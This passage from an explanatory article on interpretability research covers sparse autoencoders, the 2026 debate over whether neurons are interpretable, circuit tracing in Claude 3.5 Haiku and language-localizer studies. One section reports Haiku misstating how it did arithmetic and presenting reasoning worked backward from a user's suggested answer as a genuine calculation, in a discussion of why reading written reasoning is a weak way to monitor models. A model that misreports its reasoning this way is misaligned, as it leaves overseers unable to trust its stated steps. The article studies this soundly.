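where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list is much longer than h. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list,

ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column dᵢ of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the W and b values to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the sum penalises using many features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

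The directions of the three features above add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild h = (1, 0) exactly. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the first, which has a single active feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate that feature's strength. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

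The features have no names after training, so a person or another model reads the passages that activate each one most and writes a description, as researchers do with neurons.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic showed that the method works on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, much as the Halle Berry cell responded to both pictures and text. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

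The reconstructions were also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that after replacing one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers who want to trace a computation through several layers have to make several such replacements. Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible features in networks with random weights, so readable features don't prove that the method has succeeded.

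### Cammarata rereads the evidence

Cammarata, who helped make the original case for superposition, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. On 15 October 2026 he published a 26,000-word essay arguing against superposition. He proposes, as an informal working hypothesis, that the field misread its best examples, that most neurons are understandable as they are, and that researchers can study a network directly without training a second one to untangle it.

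He starts with the neuron for cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that both have. *Zoom In* had said the opposite. Showing the neuron V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car would help settle the question.

His argument about another old example is stronger. In 2019 he and Olah found that InceptionV1's car detector passed its signal to a group of neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In the three-feature example, this would be like a network that never computes the dot product with v₁, so storing the feature there would achieve nothing. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that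 he and Olah presented, and he knows of no one who has published another.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 made sense to researchers, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds. The smaller versions did not have more polysemantic neurons, as would be expected if lack of space makes networks combine unrelated things.

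This is good evidence against the idea that polysemantic neurons are inevitable in a network short of neurons. Its main weakness is that Cammarata, who had a hypothesis to defend, also judged which neurons were easy to interpret. The result also comes from a small image classifier and may not apply to language models.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows new responses out of old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated. The Aniston cell that also fired at Kudrow may be similar, though no one watched it develop.

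### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's best-known number comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. To see what he counted, it helps to know how its neurons work. Each one computes

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

where g and u are two lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, and so can the result. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes in the opposite direction from a positive one. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately.

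Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Results in 2023 had looked far worse. A project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

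These studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects a change in how people count. Counting poles instead of neurons also matters, because a neuron that responds to cats when positive and to cars when negative would count as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main function in about 81% of neurons, and the two functions might still be unrelated.

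Cammarata acknowledges that the number is rough. It comes from preliminary audits, and he included it mainly because early readers felt lost without one. It varies with layer depth and with what the judge regards as one thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice. It depends most on how weak activations are treated. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly at stories about other voyages and at steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly at MAGA hats. If he counts only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he has studied closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes those samples as relatively small.

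He thinks that some of the errors make neurons look worse than they are. His audit tool listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. This correction is fair, but a researcher who studies a strange response for long enough can usually find some connection, and the 90% figure depends on which connections they accept. The estimate would be more convincing if judges rated both neurons and random directions without knowing which were which.

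The work also has commercial value. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's more technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest 3% of activations in either direction.

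They then traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, because a description that is much too broad, such as "American states" for a Colorado neuron, would also do well.
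- The researchers silenced the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo. It is a more demanding test, because the predictions have to be right for each token.
- Agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This does for language what feature visualisation does for images.

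Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but others put more weight on those neurons. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also used AI agents to sort a neuron's activations into separate modes, and described each mode better than methods that write a single description in one pass. But they regard the modes as evidence of widespread polysemanticity that simpler methods had missed. Part of the dispute is therefore over whether to call a neuron with a few modes understandable or say that it has several meanings.

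Goodfire's choice of model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are much less polysemantic than those in dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token. Cammarata found the two kinds roughly similar. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the grouping. The researchers have not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

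In the same study, the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token in 23 open models and measured how many they had to keep to hold the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose with model size in all four dense families.

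| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These results are about how many neurons matter, not whether each has one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

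### What a neuron adds to the output

Anthropic also went back to studying neurons, publishing *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) on 23 November 2026. Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires, whereas most earlier work focused on which inputs make it fire.

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so researchers can study that vector directly. They use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which words the vector makes more likely. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to text about John the evangelist. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although it looks polysemantic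 from its inputs. An automated description based on those inputs does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which counters a common worry that each layer uses its own code. Facts were spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. However, those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

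This supports Cammarata's general view, but the 1% and his 2 to 4% estimate different quantities. A neuron that fires in two unrelated contexts can pass Shone and Dunlap's test if it adds the same word in both, and a shared name is a fairly minimal concept. The result also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some text positions distorts the lens, and that filtering out much of it lets the lens read the model's intermediate steps more reliably.

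Some earlier evidence for this comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that researchers can describe a model's computations with about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If so, by using the neurons themselves, researchers can often avoid the reconstruction errors that Bushnaq complained about.

### A labelled network and an understood one

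Critics mostly object to what people have concluded from the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety nonprofit, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who defended the field against sceptics in 2025, considers the essay little more than a hunch and does not think it makes the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting, but not a reason to change his overall view of interpretability.

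Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because the first is the share of a model's workings that people can explain and the second is the share of its parts that they can label. Suppose one neuron in a model is accurately labelled "this looks like a test" and another "the user wants something dangerous". Nobody could tell from these labels alone whether the model will refuse, because that depends on how strongly each neuron affects later ones, what else is active, and the attention layers, which the labels don't cover.

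The number of neurons makes this much harder. Even after researchers discard the weakest activations, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, or 286 million activations for a 1,000-token reply. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and twice as many poles. If Cammarata does not understand 2 to 4% of those poles, that is still 65,000 to 130,000, and the ones that matter for safety could be among them. Labelling at this scale is at least practical. Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* in November 2026 that its public catalogue covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

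Combinations of neurons may also behave in ways that can't be predicted from their labels. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but produced an unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that they are common. It does show that a direction's effect at one strength, or alone, is not always a reliable guide to its effect at other strengths or in combination. Cammarata accepts that combinations are an open question, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far.

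Descriptions also depend on the text researchers used. testingthewaters compares Goodfire's results with the field's original aims, which included explaining what models do in unexpected situations unlike their training data. A label that is accurate on ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

Neuron labels may be enough for some safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them as ready-made detectors and steering vectors. The neurons generally found harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training. Judging by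 tests with these neurons, most methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

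## Tracing the wiring of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of labelled neurons does not explain how they combine to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that tried to trace this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to producing a "wiring diagram" of the brain. They trace which features activate which others while Haiku answers a prompt, then test the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

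### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues thought the neurons in Haiku's MLPs were too polysemantic to trace, so they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLPs' work with features. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features replace a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

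If h(ℓ) is the vector that enters the MLP in layer ℓ, the feature strengths are

f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_e(ℓ) h(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted output of that MLP adds up contributions from the features of every layer so far:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_d(1→ℓ) f(1) + W_d(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + W_d(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ).

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, summed over layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ) for each feature. Here dᵢ is the concatenation of feature i's output vectors, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows when an already strongly active feature becomes more active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

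Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test passages, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones.

They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and add a fixed correction wherever the transcoder got something wrong. They also freeze that run's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and its factors for rescaling activations between layers. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

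### Attribution graphs

With all this held fixed, the input to a feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens of the prompt and from the error corrections. Source s contributes

A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t)

to target t, where f_s is the strength of the source. The weight w(s→t) measures how well the source's output, after the fixed attention patterns have moved it around, lines up with the direction that the target reads.

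Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital city, 0.3 from an error correction, and −0.5 from a feature that inhibits it. Its total input is 3, and the Texas feature contributes the most.

An attribution graph shows all such contributions for one prompt. It can have millions of connections even if the prompt is short, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They ignore the signs and divide each contribution by the target's total, which here gives shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.075 and 0.125. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If the "Austin" feature supplies 0.6 of the input to the output word, the path from Texas through that feature has strength 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If A now stands for the matrix of all the shares, then

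B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the paths of every length between any two nodes (I is the identity matrix). Keeping only what most influences the output typically removes nine nodes in ten, and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.

Researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. But the graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or inject a group of features in Haiku and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They settle the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

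### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. Dallas features activated Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital. The Texas features and the features for saying a capital together activated features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also had a direct connection to the features for saying "Austin".

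When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku produced words that were not capitals.

The researchers next ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas features had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still said Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. For some swaps with places that are not US states, the researchers had to activate the replacement features more strongly.

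The experiment shows that Haiku can use a state represented midway through its computation to find a capital, but not how much of the ordinary answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line, since it writes one token at a time.

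The researchers tested where this mattered by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between, for example by making "like" more probable. With those features suppressed, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", where the earlier words lead up to a different last word.

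In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a "rabbit" or "green" feature made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and Haiku continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it no longer rhymes. The injected feature evidently determines which word the line leads to, even when that word breaks the rhyme that planning would normally produce.

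Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### Explanations that do not match the computation

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues found two main pathways behind this answer. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92.

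When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to do arithmetic by a separate process.

A second case matters more for safety, because people often monitor models by reading their written reasoning. A user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine. According to the graph, it divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The actual value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76.) When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning led to those instead. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, it found the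 right root whatever answer they suggested.

Someone reading the written steps would see a calculation in the normal order, with no sign that Haiku had started from the answer. However, the researchers chose this prompt with a clear idea of what they would find, so they had not shown that the method can uncover such reasoning when nobody suspects it.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

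One reason is the transcoder's inaccuracy. Its normalised reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%. In a graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs, so nobody can trace what caused them. Some prompts have far more error nodes than others. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace why Haiku refused. The transcoder is likely to be least accurate on strange prompts like this one, which are often the prompts safety researchers care about most.

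Another reason is that the attention patterns stay fixed, so the graph shows what information attention moved but not why attention took it from one position rather than another. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but left out how Haiku identified B as correct. The researchers had to investigate separately to find three features that seemed to mark the correct option.

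The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those features.

The tests in Haiku have limits too. The researchers hold part of the network fixed during an intervention, which guarantees that some of the effects within that part match the graph, so they rely mainly on changes in the final answer. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

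Nanda's warning about negative results applies here too. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it is safe.

### The worm with a complete map

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, assembled from electron microscope images of thin slices. The diagram did not explain how the worm behaves. It mostly lacked information about whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory and how strong they were, and it could not show what the neurons did in a living worm.

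Researchers who study a language model have all of this information. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares it to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that it is still not an explanation and does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. This fits Lindsay's argument that missing data are only part of the problem.

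Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to draw a map for all prompts at once. They calculated a weight V(s→t) between every two features, which gave them what they call a "connectome" of the replacement model. Many of the strongest connections made no sense. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. The researchers corrected for this with recordings of activity:

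V′(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[f_s f_t] / E[f_t],

where E is an average over a large amount of text. If two features are never active together, V′ is zero. Many more of the top connections then made sense. A wiring diagram of the worm could not have been corrected in this way without recordings from its neurons.

A map and recordings might suggest that California features lead to "Sacramento", but an intervention that swaps those features in tests whether they cause that answer. Interventions can still be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine describes "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the functions of a part that researchers have switched off. The Dallas experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the swap produced the specific new answer that the graph predicted.

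### Repeating the experiments on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the study on Haiku itself, because Anthropic has not published the model's weights. In May 2025 the company released code for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Later that year, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reviewed the results in a joint post. By then people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website, and several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, though the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting.

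The tools also need less computing power than they used to. With the open library in *CLT-Forge* (2026), training a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-weight Llama model took 17 hours on eight graphics processors. In the resulting graphs, about 80% of the influence on the output came from the prompt and the rest from error nodes.

The Dallas result has held up fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that circuits for this kind of multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, look similar to Claude's.

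The account of addition is less secure. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. The joint post explains that transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features, so that a smooth operation looks like a table of memorised cases. It also calls the graphs "execution traces". Each graph shows how a model added two particular numbers, so researchers have to compare many to learn how it adds in general.

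### Whether other models plan rhymes

The rhyme result has been the most disputed, partly because researchers test for planning in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen require a model to represent the coming rhyme in a way that affects the last word, and to use that representation to write a line that leads there. They studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test whether the words in between prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word and had the model supply it again, while still steering towards that rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after a line written under steering as after the original line. These models usually identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the rest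 of the line to lead to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered at a single token, using the difference in average activation between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. To check whether the earlier words of the second line led up to its ending, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model finish what was left. Every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues call planning "a universal mechanism".

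This test is easier to pass, because a line can make its rhyme somewhat more likely than chance without preparing for it better than another line would. However, Hanna and Ameisen kept steering during their test, which could have hidden a small effect of the line itself.

The studies' findings also differ from the Haiku result on where the plan is. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering on the last word of the first line, but steering on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering on the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because it would also change the rhyme in a model that only attends back to that word when producing the rhyme.

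Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between these possibilities more directly. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the newline. They replaced the newline's activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word. The probe had again found information that most of the models did not use there. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

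In Gemma, the information moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. The attention part of each layer has several heads, which move information separately. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five heads. Patching any single head had no measurable effect.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) came closest to repeating Anthropic's experiment, using cross-layer transcoders on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a rhyme feature worked only right before the rhyming word, and the effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. When Jacopin injected the feature at the newline, the models almost always wrote the injected word as the first word of the line, and the rhyme did not change. In a last test without a transcoder, Jacopin replaced the newline's whole activation at every layer with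 one from a poem with another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not a refutation of it. The models were far smaller than Haiku, and the study looked for features by the words they promote, which could miss features that represent a plan. Two teams using simpler methods found that Gemma-3-27B uses the newline in a similar way, which makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more believable. But most of the open models researchers have tested do not seem to plan rhymes that way.

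### Shortcuts that come from the transcoder

A more basic objection is that the transcoder may reach the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this on a small logical network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps because its features can write to any later layer. If A causes B and B causes C, the feature for A can produce C's output directly, which avoids the penalty for activating another feature. A blog version of the work gives preliminary evidence that in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

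Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed both a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row and Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the seven to features in the first layer and no longer showed the mutual strengthening. The researchers accepted this risk because the cross-layer graphs were much easier to read.

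This bias makes the main finding of the Dallas experiment more convincing, since Texas showed up as a separate step even though the method tends to remove such steps. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a transcoder that skipped Texas would produce the same connection.

Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing a model's own neurons, using a method built by Arora and colleagues, because there is then no second network that could learn a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier compared transcoders with neurons and found that transcoders did better on all their measures of interpretability and completeness. But those measures are not enough to tell which approach is more faithful to the model.

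## Looking for a language area in language models

Attribution graphs trace how a model reached a particular answer. Neuroscientists usually begin at a coarser level and ask which parts of the brain a whole ability, such as language, depends on. They find candidate areas with brain scans, then study people whose strokes damaged those areas. Several groups have taken the same two steps with language models, but disagree about whether the models have anything like a language area.

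### Sentences and non-words

To find the language areas of a person's brain, researchers scan the person while they read sentences ("the dog chased the cat all day long") and strings of non-words ("lut ree umly lond e wam goving hom"). Both involve looking at rows of letters, so subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences mostly cancels the activity of visual areas. The areas that still respond more to sentences probably process words, grammar or meaning. This kind of contrast is called a functional localizer. Researchers run it on each person separately because the exact location of these areas varies between people.

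The language areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond much less to arithmetic or music than to language. Evidence that language depends on these areas comes from strokes, because scans alone cannot show it. People with damage confined to these areas have severe trouble with language, but their arithmetic, reasoning and grasp of other people's beliefs stay largely intact.

This could still happen if language were simply the most fragile ability. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs language but not arithmetic, and damage to another does the reverse. Fragility could explain either result alone, but not both.

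### Removing 1% of the units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same kind of test, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from brain research. Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer therefore has 131,072 units. For each one they calculated

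t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations on sentences and on non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. They treated the units with the highest t as the model's language network, set them to zero, and tested the model's language. For comparison, they did the same with three equally large sets of units picked at random from the rest.

Averaged over the ten models in this experiment, the scores (in %) were:

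| Benchmark | Intact | 0.125% removed, language units | 0.125% removed, random units | 1% removed, language units | 1% removed, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym (grammar) | 80.8 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP (choosing the acceptable sentence of two) | 82.7 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE (broader language understanding) | 56.5 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so removing 1% of the units destroyed most of the ability that BLiMP measures. The models differed a lot in how sensitive they were to losing units. Gemma-2B lost 42 points on SyntaxGym when the researchers removed just 46 units. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost no points when they removed its top 163 units, but lost 26 when they removed its top 1,310.

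The damage also looks broader than a loss of grammar. Mistral-7B without its language units continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the separation between language and thought seen in people. A language model receives every task as text, so losing the ability to process text also stops it from doing arithmetic. An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where several of the researchers work, nevertheless compares the models to stroke patients, who often have severe language impairments "while everything else is intact".

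The language units also resembled human language areas in how they responded to different kinds of text. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to grammatical nonsense such as "the bonter melivered the perlen", and least to scrambled non-words. Small sets of language units were better than random units at predicting brain scans of people reading, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the sets contained 0.5% or more of the model's units.

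Even accurate predictions like these do not show that the model and the brain area process language in the same way. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, gives the example of a text-only model that predicted activity in auditory cortex, which processes sound. It succeeded only through word length, which presumably helped because longer words take longer to say.

### The outlier objection

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers a different explanation for the damage. In many models, a few outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer based on differences in activation is likely to pick these neurons because their activations are so large. Setting them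 to zero would then wreck the model even if they had nothing to do with language. Zeroing is destructive in any case, since activations are seldom zero in normal use.

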